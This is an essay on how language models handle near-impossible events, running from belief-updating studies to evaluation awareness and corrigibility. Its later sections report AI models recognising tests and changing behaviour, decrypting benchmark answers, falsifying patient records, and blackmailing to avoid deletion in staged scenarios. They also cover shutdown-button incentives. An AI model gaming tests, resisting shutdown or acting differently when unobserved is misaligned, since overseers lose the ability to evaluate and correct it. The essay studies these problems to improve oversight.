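With regular conditional probabilities, the result of conditioning on a probability-zero event depends on which variable was measured. A model that fits this theory should draw different conclusions about two equal voltages depending on whether a meter shows that their difference is 0 or that their ratio is 1.

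### Grades of impossibility

We can ask whether models distinguish between degrees of impossibility before asking how they revise such beliefs. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) tested people and models on 70 event descriptions, each with several endings. It defines an inconceivable event as one that nobody could make sense of in any possible world. One group of 149 people sorted the descriptions into categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable ones. Another group of 50 rated how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100.

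| Category | Example | Answers matching the researchers' category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Chilling a drink using ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Chilling a drink using snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | Chilling a drink using fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Chilling a drink using yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

The likelihood ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable, but people usually put the two in different categories. Hu and colleagues conclude that people don't sort events simply by applying thresholds to how likely they seem.

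The slider may be too coarse to support that conclusion. To illustrate the threshold account, Hu and colleagues suggest that impossible events might have a probability of one in a million and inconceivable ones one in a trillion, a difference nobody could mark on a scale from 0 to 100. They leave open whether the two categories differ in degree or in kind.

The researchers also measured the probability that five transformers, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, gave each ending. On average, all five ranked the categories in the expected order, with inconceivable endings less probable than impossible ones. A baseline that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text didn't separate the four categories. The inconceivable endings were more common in text than the others, so word frequency can't explain why the transformers found them less probable.

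These results are probabilities of strings, so they may not be priors on the claims themselves, though they look like tiny priors of different sizes. A false sentence can be common, such as "The moon is made of green cheese."

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, instead recorded the networks' internal activations at the final full stop of paired sentences from different categories, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". For each pair of categories, they subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over many sentence pairs. They call the resulting direction a modal difference vector. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along this direction.

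The experiments covered 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. In the five with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified sentences from three other datasets at least as accurately as sentence probability did, and sometimes far more accurately. Sentence probability did especially badly on pairs like "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence with "traveler" in place of "microscope". Only the second describes something that could happen, but "microscope" is more closely related to research. Results for the smaller models were mixed.

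The distinctions appeared in a consistent order as models got larger, as training went on, and from early layers to late ones. The models first separated inconceivable sentences from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also have trouble with that last distinction and tend to call improbable events impossible.

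The directions capture finer differences too. The researchers used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and compared this with a prediction based on sentence probability. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
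| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

### A ranking of beliefs or of sentences?

Spohn's ranking functions also sort claims by how surprising they would be, so one could read these directions as such a ranking. Some evidence supports this. The researchers found the directions using violations of physics, but the directions also worked on biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with two wings. The examples about staying awake differ by only a word or two, so the grading seems to depend on knowledge of the world.

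Adding these directions to a model's activations can also change what it writes. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon". With the direction for impossible events added, its completions included "video game" and "snake". With the direction for inconceivable events, they included "smile". Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and some of the altered completions were broken text.

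But the direction separating impossible from inconceivable sentences tracked how easily people could picture the sentence, which differs from how likely the event is. And if nothing could count as chilling a drink using yesterday, the sentence describes no event. In the formal theories it would correspond to the empty event. A Popper space never allows conditioning on the empty event, so an agent can't fall back on it, however surprised it is.

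A ranking of beliefs also has to determine what the agent believes after it learns something it had disbelieved. Neither study tested this. Researchers could tell a model that one of two impossible events has happened and check whether it favours the one closer to "possible" along the direction. Until someone does, it is safer to say only that models grade how plausible a described event is, not that they have an order of fallback beliefs.

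### Does evidence add up?

Evidence can overcome a tiny prior only if the model accumulates it. Small transformers can do this almost perfectly. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained one with 2.67 million parameters on codes that each matched 20 inputs one to one with 20 outputs. Each sequence used a new code, which the network had to infer from the pairs already shown. After seven pairs, the seven used outputs have probability zero for a new input, and each of the other 13 has probability 1/13.

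The uncertainty in the network's predictions differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits. A similar network tracked the hidden states of random five-state processes to within 0.0001 bits. Agarwal and colleagues tested the first network on codes that obeyed the one-to-one rule, so it never saw a used output return for a new input. The results show that a transformer can learn to rule hypotheses out, but not what it does when something it has ruled out happens.

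Large language models are less accurate. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested them with statements like "My favourite author is Jane Austen". They measured the odds a model gave Austen over Shakespeare before and after the speaker mentioned liking "social observers". They also measured the probability it gave to that remark from an Austen fan and from a Shakespeare fan. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of those two probabilities should equal the factor by which the odds change.

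Across 6,460 comparisons of this kind, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes (on a logarithmic scale) ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, but all of them changed their odds too little. In the ten models with detailed results, the slope of actual against predicted changes was between 0.30 and 0.48 instead of the correct 1. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 100 multiplies them by only about 9.

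If the same slope held for a claim that started at one in a million, it would take 13 tenfold pieces of evidence, instead of six, to make the odds even. Under-updating of this kind would delay a change of mind but not prevent it. However, a taste for Austen is not a nearly impossible claim, and the slope might be much lower near zero. Imran and colleagues tested only base models, and they acknowledge that the probability of some words may be a poor measure of belief. They also found that the slope was lower when the evidence sentences were less probable, so part of the shortfall may come from their method.

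The format of the evidence also affects how much weight models give it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters either a list of coin tosses or a summary of the totals, then added new tosses to measure how much each model's estimate changed. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a probability of 1/2, but the next toss should change the first estimate much more. A belief based on 64 tosses should carry as much weight as 64 new tosses, whether the model saw a list or a summary.

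The 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 when presented as a list, and between 9 and 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Three of the models did much better when they reasoned in writing before answering. They wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and the 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either format. Li and colleagues propose that models re-estimate the amount of evidence behind a belief from the text each time, rather than keeping a count. Such a model might accept an unlikely claim after reading a list of observations but reject it after reading a summary of the same ones.

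It should also take independent evidence to overcome a tiny prior. If a source is right 65% of the time, each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Raising odds of one in a million above even therefore takes 23 independent reports. Copies of a single report should multiply the odds by 1.86 only once, however many there are.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested how models combine reports that may depend on each other. Each problem had two sources with three reports each. The prompt specified how strongly a source's reports depended on each other, so the correct probability was known. Three agreeing reports count as three if their errors are independent, as one if they are copies, and as something in between if they are partly dependent.

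The researchers asked four models to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 problems, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. The same instruction made a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. So a sentence in the prompt about how to count evidence can change how much that evidence shifts a model's estimate.

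These studies fit a rough version of the tiny-prior theory, in which evidence accumulates but models often give it the wrong weight. They don't show whether the theory holds for claims that models find nearly impossible, because none of them started with such a claim.

### False facts that contradict strong knowledge

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) did use claims of that kind. Sutradhar and Roger generated about 10,000 false facts and sorted them by the strength of the model's prior. The "egregious" ones contradict things the model knows well, like the claim about light and sound. Others are subtle errors or false versions of real events. The last group describes events after the model's training data ends, so the model has no prior to overcome.

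The researchers placed each false fact in a labelled part of the prompt and counted how often the model acted on it without naming the prompt as its source. Before fine-tuning, their main model, Qwen3-8B, did this for only 9% of simple questions. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on documents that assumed other false facts were true, with each document's fact in the same part of the prompt. The rate for new facts rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

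For comparison, the researchers trained separate models on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. When a user disputed the fact, these models kept to it more often than the model that had only read it in the prompt. Egregious facts were among those the prompted model gave up most often. This is roughly what we would expect if the model gave those facts tiny priors, since a less probable claim should need more support. But the model also often gave up facts about later events, which should have been the easiest to accept if only the prior mattered. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model knows nothing about such events, so it attributes the fact to the prompt.

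The study is an imperfect test of the formal theories for two other reasons. The prompt contained a bare assertion instead of accumulating evidence. Fine-tuning also changes the network's parameters and therefore its conditional probabilities, whereas an agent that conditions keeps the conditional probabilities it had.

It can also be hard to tell belief from compliance. In a later stage of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on a fact without mentioning the prompt. This could have taught the model merely not to mention its source, so they also checked how often words like "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the network's activations as it answered. When the fact was false, these words appeared often in the original model but rarely in the fine-tuned one. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuned model wasn't treating the fact as false internally.

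### Do models switch only when something contradicts them?

Gradual updating on coin tosses and favourite authors doesn't count against a ranked list of measures, because those models started out uncertain. When the main measure on a list gives several hypotheses positive probability, updating shifts probability between them gradually, as in ordinary conditioning. The theories make different predictions only when the main measure gives a hypothesis probability zero.

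Some of the beliefs that Li and colleagues gave models did seem fixed. They told models to assume that a coin had a particular probability of heads, then showed them 16 tosses that suggested otherwise. None of the models revised the assumed probability when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, but four did when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar split when the prompt reported a rate from another source instead of instructing the model to assume it. The new tosses had no effect on the model's answer to the first question, but in its answer to the second, the reported rate had only as much weight as 54 tosses. The two answers should match once the expected number of heads is divided by 100, so a model with a ranked list would treat the questions alike. The most extreme rates in the study were 0.05 and 0.95, so heads and tails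 were always both possible and the new tosses could never rule out a rate.

Models can also switch when nothing has contradicted them. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten models a simple rule, which was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, B has priority and the highest score. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice, but the models often changed their answer. They did much better when another candidate had the highest score and the answer really should have changed. The researchers found mostly similar results on three established reasoning tests:

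| Task | Accuracy before withdrawal | After, when the answer should stay | After, when it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Tracking a changing situation (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

Having models give a short reason before answering raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% on the candidates whose selection should have stood. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, raising accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks when the answer should have stayed the same.

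This is hard to reconcile with a ranked list, because withdrawing one reason for choosing B doesn't contradict the choice. It doesn't fit ordinary conditioning on the remaining evidence either, since the scores alone make B the right answer. The models may treat the withdrawal as a hint that B is wrong, because people don't usually withdraw a statement unless it matters. They would then be conditioning on the fact that the user withdrew the statement, as prisoner 3 should have conditioned on the fact that the guard gave his answer. Park and colleagues don't establish why the models change their answers.

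### Do answers about nested conditions fit together?

Bayes' theorem follows from applying the chain rule twice, so the test by Imran and colleagues also indirectly tests the chain rule. Models passed it only roughly. The conflicting answers about coins are another reason to doubt that models follow the chain rule, because a model whose probability depends on the wording of the question won't reliably satisfy any equation that links several answers.

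Both results concern conditions with ordinary probabilities, where the ratio formula already determines the answers. None of these studies tests the rule on nested conditions that a model finds nearly impossible, where Popper functions add something. A test could ask three separate copies of a model about broken, tampered and jammed sensors, then check whether the answers multiply as the rule requires.

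### Does it matter how the evidence arrives?

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models an everyday situation and a statement about it, then added one sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground suggests rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

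In all 15 configurations (a model together with its settings), the first wording moved probabilities in the right direction, by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The second wording had a smaller effect in 13 of them, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. In some configurations it also made models more likely to move probabilities in the wrong direction. The dataset records only the direction of the changes, so Jhang makes no claim about how large they should have been.

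This fits the idea that evidence comes from a source with several possible outputs, but it doesn't favour regular conditional probability over the other theories. "There is a festival" and "someone said there is a festival" are different events, so different responses to them are consistent with any of the theories. Regular conditional probability also doesn't justify different responses to a list of tosses and its summary, since the order of the tosses gives no information about the coin's bias.

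To test the distinctive prediction, researchers would have to give a model the same zero-probability fact through two variables. For example, they could say that two voltages have a difference of 0, or that they have a ratio of 1. None of these studies does this. The model would also have to answer without writing out the calculation, because otherwise the test would mostly measure its knowledge of probability theory.

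Jhang's results also show why a stated probability of zero may not mean much. When models gave a single number, it was often at most 5% or at least 95%. When they gave five weighted estimates instead, the share of these extreme answers fell in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points.

### An experiment to test the switch

The theory that models assign these claims tiny real priors fits the evidence best so far, but mainly because models accumulate ordinary evidence and nobody seems to have tested the alternative directly. A direct test would need both a long run of improbable observations and a single impossible one.

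Researchers could tell a model that an intact sensor reports "door open" on 10% of nights and a tampered one on 90%, that tampering is almost unheard of, and that an intact sensor can never produce a certain error code. One version of the log would contain only "open" reports, covering anywhere from one night to 50. Another would contain a week of ordinary reports followed by the error code.

| | Many "open" reports | One error code |
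|---|---|---|
| Tiny real prior | Odds of tampering rise ninefold with each report | Rules out a sound sensor |
| Ranked list | Tampering stays at probability zero | Sudden switch to the fallback |
| Threshold rule | No switch at first, then a sudden one | Sudden switch |
| A model that never revises | No change | No change |

The first two theories both predict a large change after the code, so we need the long run of reports to tell them apart. We still need the code to distinguish a ranked list from a model that never updates.

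Researchers would have to measure odds on a logarithmic scale. If the probability of tampering starts at one in a million, it is still below 1% after four reports but passes 50% on the seventh. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that updated this way would appear to do nothing and then switch suddenly, much like the threshold rule.

They should also continue some logs with "shut" reports after the code. If the model assigned probability zero to the sensor being sound, no number of these reports could make it rely on the sensor again. If it treated "never" as "very rarely", enough of them would. Other versions should vary the question's wording, compare direct answers with written reasoning, and state that the reports are independent.

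One difficulty is that a language model receives its evidence as text, which may be mistaken, fictional or part of a test. A model with a ranked list could explain away the error code as a misprint and never encounter a contradiction that triggers the switch. Small transformers trained for the purpose would avoid much of this problem. With the secret codes, for example, researchers could assign an output that is already in use to a second input, then check whether the network still avoids repeating outputs or abandons the one-to-one rule.

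Shao and colleagues could have tested something similar in large models. They left out every case in which a source's three reports were described as exact copies but disagreed, because exact copies can't disagree. Including those cases would show what a model does when the evidence contradicts its instructions, and whether it then doubts the reports, the source or the claim that the reports were copies.

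## Can tests show how a model will act in an unprecedented situation?

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early version of Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, and couldn't persuade it that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* quotes his account of showing the model articles, images and Wikipedia entries. The model replied that they were all fake and pointed to small details in the pictures as signs that an AI had made them. Karpathy then noticed that its search tool was switched off. Once the model could search the web itself, it accepted the date.

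The model's training data ran only through 2024, according to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Karpathy also suspected that this version had an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. But the released version had similar trouble even when the system prompt gave the correct date. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), Alice Blair describes asking it to edit an issue of her newsletter about AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model took this date to be in the future and decided that the newsletter was fiction. It then returned its edits without mentioning any of this.

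Access to search didn't always help. *Gemini's hypothetical present* gives examples from February 2026 in which the model found real news and dismissed it in its reasoning as satire, simulation or speculation. In one case it took the current date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable.

### Why a surprise can look like a test

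A model that applies Bayes' theorem could assign a high probability to being in a test. Suppose that 1% of sessions are tests, and that an alarm about a reactor appears in 1 in 100 tests but only 1 in a million ordinary sessions. Out of 100 million sessions, 1 million are tests, and 10,000 of those contain the alarm. The other 99 million are ordinary, and 99 of those contain it. When the alarm appears, the model should therefore assign a probability of 10,000/10,099, or about 99%, to the session being a test.

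The answer depends on all three inputs:

| Probability of a test beforehand | Probability of the alarm in a test | Probability of the alarm in ordinary use | Probability of a test after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
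| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The last two rows involve probability zero. If a model assigns the alarm probability zero in ordinary use but not in tests, a single alarm raises its probability of being in a test to 1, however unlikely tests were beforehand. If it assigns the alarm probability zero in tests too, the formula gives 0/0 and the model needs a fallback.

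Gemini's mistake about the date looks like an error in the third input. Any text in its training data about events in November 2025 must have been a forecast, fiction or an error, so genuine news from that month had probability zero in that data. But people always use a model after its training data ends, so it should expect later dates. If Gemini had given a later date a probability of nearly 1 in ordinary use and 1/2 in a test, seeing one would have lowered its probability of being in a test from 1% to about 0.5%.

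This may also explain why Karpathy's evidence didn't convince the model. If a model assigns almost no probability to genuine articles from 2025, but assumes a prankster could fake any number of them, each new article raises the probability it assigns to a prank. The model needed a better estimate of how often it would see such articles. One reader of *Gemini's hypothetical present* suggests teaching models during training that their search results will eventually surprise them.

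The first input, the prior probability of a test, may also have been wrong. When Blair asked Gemini 3 for the chance that a casual coding task was an evaluation, its answers ranged from 10% to 65%. Blair suspects that Google trained it on so many evaluations that it came to expect them everywhere. Raising a prior of 10% to even odds takes evidence only 9 times as likely in a test as in ordinary use, while raising a prior of 1% takes evidence 99 times as likely.

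A model can produce explanations other than "real" and "fake". In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes showing that earlier model a security camera picture. It replied that the year was wrong, and eventually settled on the explanation that it was in April 2024 and the user was sending it information from 2025.

### How often do models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking 12 models to classify a total of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real transcript, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

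The measurement is sensitive to the choice of questions and transcripts. Some questions that worked well with one model worked barely better than chance with another. Every model rated real conversations as more natural when a Claude model had written the replies, so the choice of real transcripts can change which model appears most aware.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) searched the written reasoning of 15 models for signs that they were treating a task as an evaluation. For 11 of them, the rate of such signs stayed below 5% in every condition.

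These low rates aren't very reassuring, because a model can internally represent the difference between test prompts and real ones without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A simple linear measurement of the activations separated test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six, but at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness. The prompts that looked most test-like internally were hardly more likely than others to make a model mention a test.

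Developers' own reports give higher figures for some models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of test runs where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read the network's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

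*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that the research organisation Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and gave the model's awareness of testing as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate the model's alignment.

### Does the belief change what a model does?

People often assume that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, and some evidence supports this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour becomes more common when researchers remove a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they add it.

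But recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model, asked to find obscure information on the web, instead worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found effects in both directions with Gemini. It used three sets of scenarios. In one, the model finds gaps in patient records just before an audit that the clinic has to pass. In another, it can cheat at a number-guessing game, and in the third it can avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. Gemini acted unethically almost as often when its reasoning clearly described the scenario as artificial as it did overall. What mattered was the kind of artificial scenario it had in mind:

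| What Gemini took the scenario to be | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to trick it | Fewer |
| A safety test | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

The pattern had exceptions. In one run, Gemini identified the scenario as "a classic AI ethics test" and called it an "incredibly clever puzzle", but still falsified the data. The researchers also note that correlations don't prove that the model's view of the scenario caused its choices.

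*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides causal evidence from a study of how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

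This may explain why other studies seem to disagree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that adding one line, which said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. That line hints at the purpose of the test as well as its existence, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

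Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that testers often can't treat their results as even a best case or a worst case, because the effect doesn't always go in one direction. Cheema makes a related complaint that, for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported how often awareness shaped a choice but gave almost no indication of whether the choices got better or worse.

### Staged emergencies and real ones

A staged emergency may therefore show overseers only how a model acts when it suspects a test. A model may also mistake a real emergency for a staged one, as Gemini mistook real news for fiction.

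In the reactor example, the model's suspicion that it is being tested is correct about 99% of the time. It is wrong in the 99 sessions where the alarm is real, and those matter most. If the model treats them as simulations, and if Google DeepMind's correlations hold in real use, it may also act less ethically than usual.

A model can avoid the second problem by weighing the stakes, without changing its beliefs. Suppose responding properly to an alarm takes 1 unit of effort, and ignoring a real one does 10,000 units of harm. The alarm has about a 0.98% chance of being real, so the expected harm from ignoring it is about 98 units, and the model should respond. Anthropic's written guidance for Claude, which cheema quotes, similarly says it is prudent to act "as if the consequences may be real".

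This reasoning fails for a model that assigns a real emergency probability zero. Ignoring the alarm then has an expected harm of zero, so the model saves its 1 unit of effort however large the potential harm. Giving a real emergency an infinitesimal probability doesn't help, because an infinitesimal multiplied by 10,000 is less than 1. A ranked list of probability measures doesn't help either if only a fallback measure allows for a real emergency, because the saved effort settles the choice under the main measure. To respond to the alarm, the model has to give a real emergency a positive probability that isn't infinitesimal.

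The usual remedy for the first problem is to make tests more realistic, but this can make the second one worse. Suppose the model knows that 99.9% of the 10,000 staged alarms contain some flaw that real alarms never have. Only 10 staged alarms are flawless, while all 99 real ones are, so a flawless alarm has only a 9% chance of being a test. If the testers improve until half the staged alarms are flawless, that chance rises to 98%.

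Even a perfectly realistic staged alarm is evidence of a test, because alarms are much more common in tests than in ordinary use. Google DeepMind's researchers describe a similar problem in practice. They find it very hard to get a model to do anything surprising or concerning without adding drama or another unnatural element to the scenario.

Testers can also change the model's internal state instead of the scenario. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method works best for finding hidden bad behaviour. If a model behaves well in a test and badly after the adjustment, testers have something to investigate, though the adjustment itself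 may have caused the behaviour. If a model behaves badly because it thinks it is solving a puzzle, and better after the adjustment, Google DeepMind's researchers consider that only weak evidence that it is safe.

### Estimating rare behaviour

Testers can avoid most artificial cues by reusing real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the last reply from recent conversations and having an unreleased model write a new one. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 which transcripts were tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.4% of real transcripts, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional tests.

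OpenAI can also check the method's predictions after release. The company estimated how often its models would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about their use of tools. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were around 10 times larger. Before release, the simulations would also have revealed a new problem where a model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

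Sampling works badly for very rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Two earlier methods aim to estimate the probability of rarer outputs from the same number of samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested small transformers on outputs with probabilities as low as about one in a billion. Its most successful approach was importance sampling, which chooses inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that choice. If a certain input makes up one in a million ordinary inputs but one in ten of the chosen ones, each appearance gets a weight of 1/100,000.

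A language model gives a probability to every possible reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to calculate how likely each prompt in a set was to produce a harmful reply, even if it hadn't yet produced one. The highest likelihood in the set grows in a regular way with the number of prompts, so they could predict the risk for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

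All three methods estimate how often a behaviour occurs across a specified distribution of inputs. They work less well for an unprecedented event, which that distribution may not include. Importance sampling, for example, gives an input a weight of zero if its ordinary probability is zero, whatever the model does with it. Replaying past conversations has the same limitation, since none of them contains an event that has never happened.

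Even an event that the distribution includes can be too rare to affect the estimate. If one conversation in a million contains a certain emergency, and a model mishandles it every time, its overall failure rate from this cause is only one in a million, which is below the lowest rate OpenAI can measure. To learn how often the model fails given the emergency, testers have to stage the emergency, and the model may recognise it as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

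### Asking a model to assume the unlikely

Testers could instead describe an emergency and ask the model to assume that it has happened. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss such requests to a pure predictor, which continues a document from the beginning we give it. They warn that the least unlikely explanation for that beginning may not be the one we had in mind.

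The main example from Hubinger and colleagues is a request for brilliant research on AI safety. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to people writing such a paper by the date on its first page, and one in 100,000 to an advanced AI writing it. Given that the paper exists, the probability that an AI wrote it is 10/11, or about 91%. The predictor may then write what that AI would write, and if the most likely such AI has harmful aims, the paper could be misleading or dangerous. The more impressive the research we ask for, the less likely it is that people wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend using predictors this way for work at or slightly above human level, but not far beyond it.

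The same thing could happen with an imagined emergency. Most existing text in which an AI system faces a reactor alarm is probably fiction or part of a test, so a predictor asked to continue such a text may write what an AI in a thriller would do. Modern assistants have had further training and are not pure predictors, but Gemini's tendency to treat scenarios as role-play suggests that the problem remains.

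### What ordinary behaviour can tell us

If testers can't reliably stage an unprecedented event or ask the model about one, they have to rely on how it behaves in other situations. In the formal theory, that behavior doesn't guarantee how the model will act in an unprecedented one, because Pruss's mixing result showed that an agent's ordinary probabilities don't constrain its fallback.

Trained networks are more constrained than that because they use the same parameters for every input. For example, models kept most of their usual scores when researchers split English text into tokens in ways that training had excluded. The estimates from OpenAI's simulations were also still of some use when the company used public conversations from the WildChat dataset instead of its own recent traffic, though their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

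However, a network can reliably apply a rule to new situations and still have learned the wrong rule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known video game experiment. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin reveals this immediately, but more tests on the original levels could not have done so, because both rules produce the same behaviour there.

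This seems the most useful approach for overseers too. A model that reports alarms to prevent harm may behave just like one that reports them because someone is watching, as long as someone always is. Testers can look for ordinary situations where the two would differ, such as a minor fault that nobody else is likely to notice. Minor faults are common in real work, so one more gives the model little reason to suspect a test.

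The result for minor faults still has to hold in major emergencies. Testers can partly check this by making the faults gradually more serious and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes smoothly. But beyond some point the faults are so rare in ordinary use that the model has good reason to think they are staged, so testers can't extend the check to major emergencies.

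## What happens when an agent's design makes it treat an event as impossible?

Some AI designs make an agent assign probability zero to an event, or act as if it did. A designer may do this on purpose, to stop the agent from interfering with its off switch, or by accident, by omitting people's real goal from the goals it considers. An agent that can predict its own choice also assigns probability zero to every action it won't take.

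Much of this work concerns corrigible agents. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down.

### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve more if it keeps running. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. A capable AI would first take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's utilities so that it values an explosion exactly as much as no explosion.

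Soares and colleagues apply this to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores its normal work, and another, U_S, scores safe shutdown. If the agent simply switches from U_N to U_S after a press, it may try to prevent the press if shutdown is worth too little, or to provoke it, perhaps by doing harm, if shutdown is worth too much.

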